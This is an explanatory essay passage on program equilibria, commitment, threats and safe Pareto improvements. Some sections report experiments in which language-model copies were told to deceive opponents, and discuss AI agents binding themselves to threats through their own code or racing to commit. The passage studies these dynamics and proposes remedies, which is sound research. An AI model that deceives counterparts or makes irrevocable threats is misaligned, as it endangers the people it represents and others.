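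The table also shows why there is no single correct way to reciprocate. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, constrained maximizers and reciprocal cooperators all get 2, and neither displaces the other. More elaborate rules can upset this result. Philipps describes one that defects only against Danielson's reciprocal cooperators, as someone might if they thought those cooperators were monsters. In *Competition among cooperators* (2002), Danielson took up a finding by Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan that many reciprocal strategies can survive selection. He also found that constrained maximization is not the only equilibrium, and that reciprocal cooperators can exploit and replace more tolerant cooperators.

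### Programs that prove things about each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz generalized this kind of game. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code, and each program then outputs its player's act. Tennenholtz called an equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium. His example program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each, while a player who submits a different program against it faces defection and gets at most 1.

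This is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, but two people who write the same rule in slightly different words defect against each other. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it (summarized in Lin, Zhu and colleagues, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025). FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that its proof system proves only true statements.

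FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, though the reason is harder to see. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which looks like the problem of two constrained maximizers waiting for each other to start. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 solves it. By this theorem, whenever a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. If it were provable that FairBot cooperates with its copy, FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Both copies therefore find the proof and cooperate.

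Real programs can't search forever. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version that looks only for proofs up to a fixed length. If the limit is high enough, DupocBot also cooperates with its copy. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it proves that the other program will defect. By the same reasoning, it defects against its own copy, even though its rule sounds friendlier.

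Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when these two programs meet. The programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so if one program's search succeeds, the other's does too. The programs therefore act in opposite ways. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

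FairBot and DupocBot also cooperate with programs that cooperate unconditionally, as Gauthier's agents do. Bárász and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that first checks whether its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector, which makes it more like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. If the opponent also works by searching for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the opponent's search will fail, which Duclaux and colleagues explain may take longer than the search itself.

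Programs can also predict each other by simulation, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If each program just runs the other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's remedy was a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the result. When it meets its copy, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it. A program that always defects gets 3 against Oesterheld's program 5 per cent of the time and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1.1, well below the 2 it could get by cooperating.

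No program, including these, can be best against every opponent. The only best reply to an unconditional defector is to defect. But another opponent may cooperate only with programs that would cooperate with that defector. A program that defects against the first opponent then gets at most 1 against the second, when it could have gotten 3 by cooperating with both.

### Why visible dispositions don't select an outcome

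Programs that read each other can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose both programs can see the same random number, and Row and Column plan to use it so that both cooperate 60 per cent of the time, and Row defects while Column cooperates the rest of the time. Row expects 0.6(2) + 0.4(3) = 2.4 and Column expects 0.6(2) = 1.2. Each player submits a program that follows the plan if the other program does and defects otherwise. Column expects less than the 2 she would get from mutual cooperation, but any other program would get her at most 1, so this is an equilibrium.

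The same construction works for every outcome, including averages over a lottery, that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Results of this form are called folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that circulated before anyone published it. Tennenholtz proved one for programs, and Adam Kalai and colleagues proved one in 2010 for conditional commitments in any two-person game. In their model, each player can still choose to play the original game without committing to anything.

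Visible dispositions therefore make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, and so are many unequal bargains. A player who can commit to a program first will want one that favours her. Gauthier needed a theory of fair bargaining to say which terms constrained maximizers should accept, and the folk theorems suggest that he would still have needed one if dispositions were more transparent.

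Duclaux and colleagues show how many equilibria even a short list of programs can have. They took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the two unconditional ones, and worked out how each plays against the others. In their version of the dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is worth 3, joint cooperation 2, joint defection 0 and being exploited −1. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points that can be mixed to produce all the others. These fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2. In the second, both always defect and get 0. The third is an equilibrium in which each player chooses at random among three programs. Both then cooperate 11 times in 18, and each expects 1.5.

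Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population in which programs that earn more than average become more common, to see which group it would reach. The population reached full cooperation from every random starting mixture they tried. In some runs only DupocBot survived, but in most it coexisted with an unconditional cooperator and a version of tit for tat, because all three cooperate with one another and so earn the same. This result is more encouraging for cooperation than the folk theorems, but it depends on the list of programs. With ten programs instead of eight, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation. Random starting mixtures also already contain many conditional cooperators, unlike a society of defectors.

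### When others see a disposition imperfectly

An agent can gain by making a commitment when others can see it. Heinrich von Stackelberg made this point about firms in the 1930s, and it holds in the duopoly above. An owner who could visibly commit to making 15 units would lead a profit-maximizing rival to make 7.5, and would earn 112.5 instead of 100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, note that a player who can commit to a lottery over her acts always does at least as well as in her favourite equilibrium of the original game. A player who can commit only to a single act may do worse. In matching pennies, for example, she is certain to lose if she shows her coin in advance. Like most work on the subject, their paper assumes that everyone observes the commitment perfectly.

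Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 how much can depend on this assumption. His argument can be illustrated with the farmers. Suppose the early farmer chooses whether to be someone who returns help, and her neighbour then forms an impression of her that is right nine times in ten. By the earlier calculation, if he acts on his impression, she expects 1.9 from returning help and 1.2 from being a maximizer, so she chooses to return help. But if every early farmer reasons this way, her neighbour can work out that she is trustworthy whatever his impression of her. If she strikes him as a cheat, he should conclude that he has misjudged her and help anyway. Once he ignores his impressions, she does better as a maximizer, getting 3. So there is no equilibrium in which she is certain to return help. The only equilibrium in which neither farmer randomizes is the old one, in which she is a maximizer and he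 stays at home.

The result would be the same if he were right 999 times in a thousand. Gauthier's calculations avoid the problem because they hold fixed the way people use their impressions.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that games of this kind also have an equilibrium in mixed strategies that comes close to the outcome under perfect observation. In the farmers' case, let nine in ten early farmers return help while the tenth is a maximizer. A farmer who looks trustworthy almost certainly is. A farmer who looks like a cheat is equally likely to be one or to be an honest woman whom her neighbour has misread, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Helping her is then worth 2 half the time and 0 half the time, the same as staying at home. Suppose he helps about 41 per cent of such women and all of those who look trustworthy. A woman who returns help expects:

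1 + 0.9 + 0.1(0.41) ≈ 1.94

A maximizer expects:

1 + 2[0.1 + 0.9(0.41)] ≈ 1.94

Neither kind of woman has a reason to change, and both do nearly as well as if honesty were perfectly visible. As the neighbour's judgement improves, maximizers become rarer and the payoff approaches 2. This equilibrium exists only if the neighbour is right more than two-thirds of the time, the same threshold as in the farmers' original calculation.

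The reply works well for a whole population of farmers, because the shares can stand for different people and nobody has to randomize. It is less helpful for two ideal maximizers, because Sobel's doubts about mixed equilibria apply to them. It also implies that where honesty is imperfectly visible, a few cheats help sustain cooperation, since without them nobody would have a reason to check.

Observation can also be reliable but coarse, as in the programs Duclaux and colleagues examine, which learn only roughly what sort of opponent they face. Suppose a player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent's program but chooses whichever act she likes. The opponent's program can't respond to the swap, so if neither player randomizes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect, however much else the programs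 learn about each other.

In their simulations, the change between this case and full transparency was abrupt. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. Each program had a set of opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them for certain, and it cooperated when it assigned a high enough probability to facing one of them. When the required probability was 80 per cent and the signal reflected how opponents behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a probability of only 50 per cent needed a transparency of 0.14 to cooperate, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

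### Experiments with language models

In the studies described so far, people wrote the programs and had to foresee every opponent their programs might meet. Language models can read code and write a reply to it, so researchers have begun to use them as players.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They collected 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked various models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6 per cent of the time. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so that the model had to rely on the logic alone, it was still right 84.2 per cent of the time. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

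The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play two games against each other. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, players move around a grid collecting coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. The researchers told some copies simply to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten stages in each run. At every stage, both copies saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a program to play ten rounds. Each program also received the code of the program it was facing.

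The copies with instructions to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, and all three kinds generally did best against the cooperative kind. After the first stage, only 9.9 per cent of programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds would spread in a population. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive players was stable, so which kind prevailed would depend on the starting mixture.

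These results are weaker evidence about transparent dispositions than the design might suggest. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they simplified into variants of tit for tat, which needs only the record of past rounds. Most of the cooperation may therefore come from repetition, which also supports cooperation between opaque players. The researchers also assigned the players' aims, so no model chose its own disposition.

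Lin and colleagues applied code-reading to coordination problems. The model o4-mini read one player's program, then wrote, tested and revised a program for the other player, and then repeated the process with the roles switched. The programs themselves read no code during play. In three games where both players always get the same payoff, the pair quickly settled on the best outcome. One is a larger version of Hi-Lo, with matching choices worth 2, 1 or 3 to each player, and the programs earned a combined 6 straight away. Another pays each player 11 for the best match but takes 30 from each for a near miss, and the programs earned the full 22. On a harder task, in which two players had to meet at items of food on a grid and pick them up together, some attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average fluctuated between revisions and fell in the later stages.

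This is easier than the problem Sobel's hyperrational players faced in Hi-Lo, because one program is already fixed when the model writes the other. Taking turns works less well when interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always the best reply to a fixed program that doesn't read its opponent's code.

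## What happens when the disposition is to threaten or to resist threats?

The dispositions considered so far benefit an agent because they reassure other people. An agent can also benefit from a disposition that frightens other people, such as a readiness to carry out threats whatever the consequences. The defence is a disposition to resist threats, but when an agent who has it faces one who is disposed to carry out threats, both may lose everything.

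### Gaining by giving up a choice

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by restricting his own options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this but would accept $16,000 if she had to. The buyer can say that he won't pay more than $16,000, but she has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he won't pay it. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

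Her one way out is to offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing.

A person with this kind of temperament can't be bought off. Schelling imagined a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and thought him more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A shrewd negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. Schelling also imagined a society where only the members of a cult treat "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, a member can make a final offer by saying "$16,000, cross my heart." Anyone else who names a price is only bargaining.

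A threatener has to bind himself to a response he would rather not carry out, such as ramming a car that doesn't give way. If the threat works, he never has to follow through. The person he means to threaten can protect herself by being too stubborn to give in, but she must show this before he commits himself. If he commits anyway, she resists, he carries out the threat, and both end up worse off.

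### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit imagined two people on a desert island, each transparent to the other. At first, neither ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. Then one of them makes himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he forces the other to work for him by regularly threatening to set it off. He can demand almost anything, as long as he leaves his captive's life worth living. The captive can't escape by killing him, because the bomb explodes unless its owner regularly dials a secret number.

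The captive's only way out is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always disregards threats, whatever the consequences. The owner can see the change and knows that if he made another threat, the captive would refuse and he, as a threat-fulfiller, would blow them both up. So he stops making threats, and the captive is free. But one day the owner forgets and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut that the other man has just picked. The threat-ignorer refuses, the owner carries out his threat, and both die.

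A numerical example illustrates why each man's choice was sensible. Suppose a free life on the island is worth 2 to each man. While one works for the other, the owner gets 3 and the captive 1, and an explosion leaves both with 0. Becoming a threat-fulfiller raised the owner's utility from 2 to 3, and left the captive with 1 for life. Let *e* be the probability that the owner will one day forget himself and threaten the captive anyway, and count a life cut short this way as worth 0. Becoming a threat-ignorer is then worth 2(1 − *e*) to the captive, which is more than 1 as long as *e* is below one-half.

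So each man responded well to the disposition the other had at the time. But once both had changed their dispositions, neither would prevent the explosion. A straightforward maximizer in the owner's place would not have set off the bomb, and one in the captive's place would have handed over the coconut. Parfit told the story to ask a separate question, whether refusing was rational.

The captive also escaped only because the owner had foolishly made no threat to deter him from changing his disposition. Had the owner made one, the captive, who still gave in to threats, would not have changed. What each man can gain from a disposition therefore depends on the disposition the other already has.

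### Chicken

The same payoffs fit the two drivers in a game of Chicken:

| | Column yields | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row drives straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, the best act depends on what the other player does, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row should drive straight if Column will yield, and yield otherwise. Each driver therefore wants the other to believe that she can't yield, and she can prove it by throwing her steering wheel out of the window.

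Suppose Row is deciding whether to do this. She thinks that Column has already thrown out his wheel with probability *x*, but she can't see whether he has. If he hasn't, he will see her do it and yield. Committing gets her 0 against a committed rival and 3 against any other:

0*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 3(1 − *x*)

If she stays responsive, she yields to a committed rival and gets 1. If he hasn't committed either, both yield and she gets 2:

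1*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 − *x*

Committing is better when 3 − 3*x* is greater than 2 − *x*, which happens when *x* is below one-half.

This result requires a commitment to be irrevocable and an uncommitted rival to see it in time and yield. The rival must also not take advantage of Row's responsiveness by committing later, and *x* must not depend on what Row decides.

If everyone in a population reasons this way, the share of committed drivers settles at one-half, where the two policies do equally well. A quarter of all meetings then end in a crash, and each driver expects a utility of 1.5, compared with the 2 each driver gets when two responsive drivers meet.

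Now suppose that some uncommitted drivers are disposed never to reward a commitment. They yield to a driver who still has her wheel, but they drive straight at one who has thrown it out. If every uncommitted rival has this disposition, Row is certain to get 0 if she commits, but she still gets 2 − *x* if she stays responsive. If only a share *w* of uncommitted rivals have it, committing is worth 3(1 − *x*)(1 − *w*). Even if nobody has committed yet (*x* = 0), this is more than the 2 she gets by staying responsive only when *w* is below one-third.

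A driver with this disposition is a threat-ignorer. When she meets someone who has already committed, she gets 0, where a responsive driver would get 1, so she expects 2(1 − *x*), which is *x* less than a responsive driver expects. If rivals who can read her disposition commit with a lower probability *x*′, she expects 2(1 − *x*′), which exceeds the responsive driver's 2 − *x* only if *x*′ is less than half of *x*. To do better than a responsive driver, she must therefore deter more than half of the people who would otherwise have committed against her, and her disposition can't deter anyone who committed before learning about it.

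### The race to commit

Row would do best to find out secretly whether Column has committed. She could then yield if he has and commit if he hasn't, which is worth 1*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 3 − 2*x*. When *x* is 0.2, this is 2.6, compared with 2.4 for committing without looking and 1.8 for staying responsive. But if an uncommitted Column notices that she is waiting to look, he knows she will yield if he commits, so he commits. If he notices with probability *y*, looking first is worth 2.6 − 1.6*y*. When *y* is above one-eighth, she does better to commit without looking.

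Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences generally face this pressure. Such agents don't care whether someone created their present incentives maliciously. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more. They would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, before they know much.

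Whether an agent is first in this race depends on what it knows when it chooses, not on clock time. It gives way to the commitments it has learned about by then, so staying ignorant can have the same effect as moving early. Schelling described a similar case, in which bargainers negotiate by mail and a signed "cross my heart" binds at once. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Someone known to be out of reach can have the advantage, because no message can deter him.

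DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo "equilibrium"* why looking at a rival's program can get a bargainer a worse deal, even if the rival hasn't committed to a fixed demand. Alice and Bob each choose a program to bargain for them, and Bob could read Alice's on a trusted server before choosing his own. Alice may reason that if Bob looks, he probably intends to fit his demands to hers, so she can safely write a program that demands more if he has looked. Looking would then help Bob avoid a clash but get him a worse deal, so he may prefer to risk the clash by not looking.

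DiGiovanni concludes that bargainers can have a reason not to learn what would bring them to an equilibrium. This is a serious problem for theories that assume they will reach one. It doesn't arise for Sobel's hyperrational players, because each of them would already know what the others would do before committing.

Agents who commit only to resisting bullies can still end up fighting if they disagree about what bullying is. In Kokotajlo's example, two agents each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different formulas for fairness. To see how the formulas can differ, suppose two people are dividing $100 and one of them has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could gain. Here that fraction is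 two-thirds, so the person who can use only $50 gets $33.33 and the other gets $66.67. If the person who can use only $50 has committed to the Nash share and the other to the Kalai–Smorodinsky share, each regards the other as a bully, and they fight.

One might object that people make few devastating threats and mostly avoid costly fights. Kokotajlo answers that people are bad at binding themselves. An AI system might be able to bind itself just by changing its code. Kokotajlo adds that people do make brutal threats when there is no authority over them, but is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

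*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed, as a solution, that an agent should not simulate its rival until it has committed. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

### Backing down and renegotiating

A program can avoid the damage from incompatible demands by lowering its demand when there is a clash, but this gives the other side a reason to demand more. Suppose Bob's program demands 60 per cent of some resource but settles for 40 if Alice's demand is incompatible with that. If Alice expects this, she demands 60 per cent and gets it. DiGiovanni points out that she can even write a program that demands more whenever it meets one that backs down. Bob can foresee this, so he may prefer to demand 60 per cent unconditionally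 and risk a fight.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) proposed programs that keep their demands but renegotiate the outcome when those demands conflict. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for the people they represent. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

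Each program has a default, such as insisting on its own side's favourite slot. When two renegotiating programs meet, each works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the defaults would clash, and both programs accept the same improvement on that result, such as meeting at slot 3, they carry it out. Otherwise each sticks to its default. A rival who asks for more because he is facing a renegotiator gains nothing, since doing so disqualifies him from the renegotiation.

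The two sides may still want different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, and the programs choose one that appears in both sets. They show that, under certain assumptions, each player has no reason to refuse outcomes that give the rival no more than his lowest payoff among the optimal outcomes. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1. If both players accept such outcomes, each is sure of at least 1. If a player also accepted outcomes that gave her rival more than this, he would have a reason to refuse the ones she likes best.

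This guarantee is modest but useful, since it rules out the worst results without requiring anyone to agree on what is fair. But the programs must be able to read each other exactly, and the players must submit them at the same time and be confident that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. *Update for readers*, which accompanies a plainer account of the result, now calls the assumptions about beliefs "arguably strong". It also accepts Lukas Finnveden's objection that the programs offer their fallback even to a rival who has started to renegotiate more aggressively, so he has little to lose by doing so. The proposed repair is to withdraw the offer from such rivals, but nobody has yet confirmed that this works.

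### When a softer crash invites more commitments

Renegotiation is one of a class of remedies that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) named safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that everyone does at least as well as they would have done in the original, however they would have played it. For example, two countries on the brink of war over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, people have representatives play for them and can jointly instruct these representatives to ignore some strategies or to value outcomes differently.

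Calling the improvement "safe" assumes that expecting it doesn't make people more aggressive. In Chicken, the least a driver can get in any optimal outcome is 1, so suppose the drivers agree to replace a crash with something worth 1 to each, such as an even chance of crashing or both swerving. If half of all drivers are committed, as before, the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.75. But committing is now worth 1*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 3 − 2*x*, while staying responsive is still worth 2 − *x*, so committing is better whenever *x* is below 1. If everyone responds to this incentive, everyone commits and gets 1, which is less than the average of 1.5 before the agreement.

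An agent's rivals will accept a safe Pareto improvement only if accepting it doesn't encourage her to demand more, but *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) treats how to state this condition as an open problem. One version requires her to make the same demand whether or not a rival takes part. A stricter version requires her to make the demand she would have made if she had known beforehand that he would not take part. An agent who always demands 60 per cent, but would have asked for 50 if she had known there was no safety net, meets the weaker condition but not the stricter one. The same is true of a driver who commits because she expects a softer crash. Some researchers think the stricter condition is important, though DiGiovanni says the exact argument for it is unclear.

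### Improving every outcome together

If a softer crash changes the drivers' incentives, they could try to improve the other outcomes in proportion. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how with a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede:

| | Second player dares | Second player swerves | Second player concedes |
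|---|---|---|---|
| **First player dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First player swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The players might not be able to agree on a fixed deal here, because each may expect the other to swerve and so refuse anything worth less than 5. The second player also never concedes by choice, since swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. So the players agree to choose between tokens marked "dare" and "swerve", and bind themselves to act on the result. If the first player chooses "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both choose "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. With similar arrangements for the other results, the payoffs become:

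| | Second player's token is "dare" | Second player's token is "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **First player's token is "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **First player's token is "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff *v* from daring or swerving has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, which is never lower than before. The incentives are unchanged because, in both games, daring is better for a player who thinks the other's chance of daring is below one-sixth. So a utility maximizer has no reason to play the new game differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld still have to assume that the players will in fact play the two games alike and can make binding joint commitments.

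This method does not work by itself in the simpler game of Chicken. Every outcome except the crash already gives the drivers the maximum total of 4, so the payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 cannot change, and any rescaling that keeps them fixed also keeps 0 fixed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. Suppose the drivers can transfer utility like money, and they sell the outsider a ticket for 0.2 that pays 3.6 if both of their tokens are "dare". In that event they both swerve instead of crashing, pay the outsider, and keep 0.3 each. Otherwise they share the 0.2 so that payoffs of 1 and 2 become 1.2 and 2.1, and a payoff of 3 stays the same. Each original payoff *v* therefore becomes 0.9*v* + 0.3.

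The outsider profits on average if the chance of a clash is above one in eighteen. But she has to trust that the drivers haven't secretly agreed to avoid a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that schemes with outside bettors can improve almost any game in which the players' total payoff varies. In tests on randomly generated games, their methods, especially payments between players, made safe Pareto improvements available much more often than earlier methods.

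### Giving a threatener something else to threaten

Someone who expects threats can also try to change what people threaten. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named the idea "surrogate goals" in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. On Parfit's island, the captive could make himself care about a palm tree slightly more than about his life, and let the owner see that he does. The owner would then do better to threaten the tree, because he could carry out that threat without dying. If the owner carried it out, the captive would lose only something he hadn't cared about before.

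The owner might make more threats if they became much easier to carry out. In DiGiovanni's version, the target therefore gives in to a threat against the surrogate only as readily as to an ordinary threat that would be slightly harder to carry out. This removes the owner's incentive to demand more, but it also limits how much easier the threats can be to carry out. Safe Pareto improvements of this kind make failed threats less destructive and deliberately leave bargaining power unchanged. They don't free the captive, whereas becoming a threat-ignorer did, at the risk of his life.

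It is also unclear how well these remedies would work in a commitment race. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The results on renegotiation assume that everyone commits simultaneously. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but its researchers haven't yet checked this carefully. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni drops the assumption and lets agents commit in stages and decide when to receive information about each other. An agent who needs time to prepare a sophisticated commitment might refuse all news of her rival in the meantime, to show him that he can't gain by committing first. But he might be refusing news of her for the same reason, in which case he wouldn't learn of her refusal.

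DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting, but that the systems or their developers could rule out these improvements by making commitments too hastily. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has begun to test whether current models recommend such commitments. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* reports some initial results and says that a shortage of researchers is holding the work back.

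## Can dispositions be read, and do they survive selection?

Parfit's islanders decide to change their dispositions, and the players in program games write theirs as code, but most people get their dispositions from their genes and upbringing. A disposition can spread without anyone choosing it, because the people who have it do better and leave more children or attract more imitators. Gauthier's condition still applies, so a readiness to return favours helps its owner only if other people can tell that she has it.

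### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can act as binding commitments. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) pointed out that although a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in situations that call for trust. He developed the idea the following year in a book, *Passions within Reason*. In *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) highlights guilt, which keeps people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger, which drives them to punish cheats even at a net loss to themselves.

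Guilt works like the extra value that Sobel's maximizers could place on keeping an agreement. If the early farmer's guilt about leaving her neighbour to harvest alone would outweigh her gain from doing so, she returns his help. A neighbour who can see this helps her, and because she doesn't cheat, she never feels the guilt.

Anger does the same for threats. Thieves avoid a man if they know he will avenge any theft at any cost. He is one of Parfit's threat-fulfillers, and he runs the same risk when he meets another. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank opened his book with a massacre from the Hatfield-McCoy feud, in which the killers acted against their own interests.

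*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory commits him to Gauthier's constrained maximization, and that critics have demolished that concept. But the farmer with a conscience doesn't seem to need constrained maximization, since she is still a straightforward maximizer with unusual preferences. Like Gauthier's agent, though, she needs others to recognize her disposition.

Frank thought that people could do this because the face, voice and posture are partly outside voluntary control. He also had to explain how such emotions got started, since a visible sign of honesty is useless until somebody has learned to read it. He suggested that guilt first helped people resist temptations that would have hurt them in the long run. The outward signs came with the feeling, and others learned what they meant. The sign may be general expressiveness rather than any particular expression.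 In *Emotional expressivity as a signal of cooperation*, Schug, Matsumoto and colleagues found that people who had proposed fairer splits of a sum of money showed more emotion when they later received unfair proposals. Someone whose feelings generally show is easier to read, which may be reason enough to trust her.

### When is it worth checking a partner?

Frank also explained why honest people and cheats might coexist. Suppose a share *h* of a population are cooperators and the rest are defectors. People meet at random, and the payoffs are those of the farmers' game. Either person can decline to deal, and then both get 1. A cooperator can also give up 0.25 to find out for certain whether her partner is a cooperator or a defector.

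If she trusts everybody, she gets 2 from cooperators and 0 from defectors, which averages 2*h*. If she checks, she deals with the cooperators and declines the defectors:

2*h* + 1(1 − *h*) − 0.25 = *h* + 0.75

Checking is better than trusting when *h* + 0.75 is greater than 2*h*, or when *h* is below 75 per cent. A defector gets 1 if all the cooperators check, since he can deal only with other defectors. If they all trust him, he gets 3*h* + 1(1 − *h*) = 1 + 2*h*.

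| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who trusts everyone | Cooperator who checks | Defector among checkers | Defector among trusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1 | 2.80 |

When half the population are cooperators, they check their partners and do better than defectors, so their share grows. At 90 per cent, cooperators are better off not checking. Defectors then do very well, and the share of cooperators falls. The population settles near 75 per cent cooperators, with about a third of them trusting everyone and the rest checking. A defector then meets a trusting cooperator a quarter of the time and has an expected payoff of 1 + 2(0.25) = 1.5, the same as a cooperator's.

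Cooperators who check their partners do better than defectors only if *h* + 0.75 is above 1, so they must start as more than 25 per cent of the population. Below that, there are too few good partners to make checking worthwhile. A cooperator could still refuse every deal and get 1, the same as a defector. This might keep cooperators in the population for a while, but they would no longer be cooperating with anyone.

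If checking lowers the checker's payoff by *k*, the two thresholds are *k* and 1 − *k*. A smaller *k* therefore helps cooperators get established and allows fewer defectors to persist. When *k* is above one-half, no mixture of the two types can sustain cooperation. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines defectors born with a letter D on their foreheads. In that case *k* would be zero, and defectors would disappear.

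### Why mimics survive

In this model, checks are always accurate. Evolutionary biologists objected that Frank had left out the most dangerous competitor, a defector who shows the outward signs of a cooperator. Suppose cooperators deal with anyone who has an honest face, and some defectors have one. A cooperator's expected payoff is 2*h* and a mimic's is 1 + 2*h*. The mimic does better by 1 whatever the mix of the two, so mimics spread.

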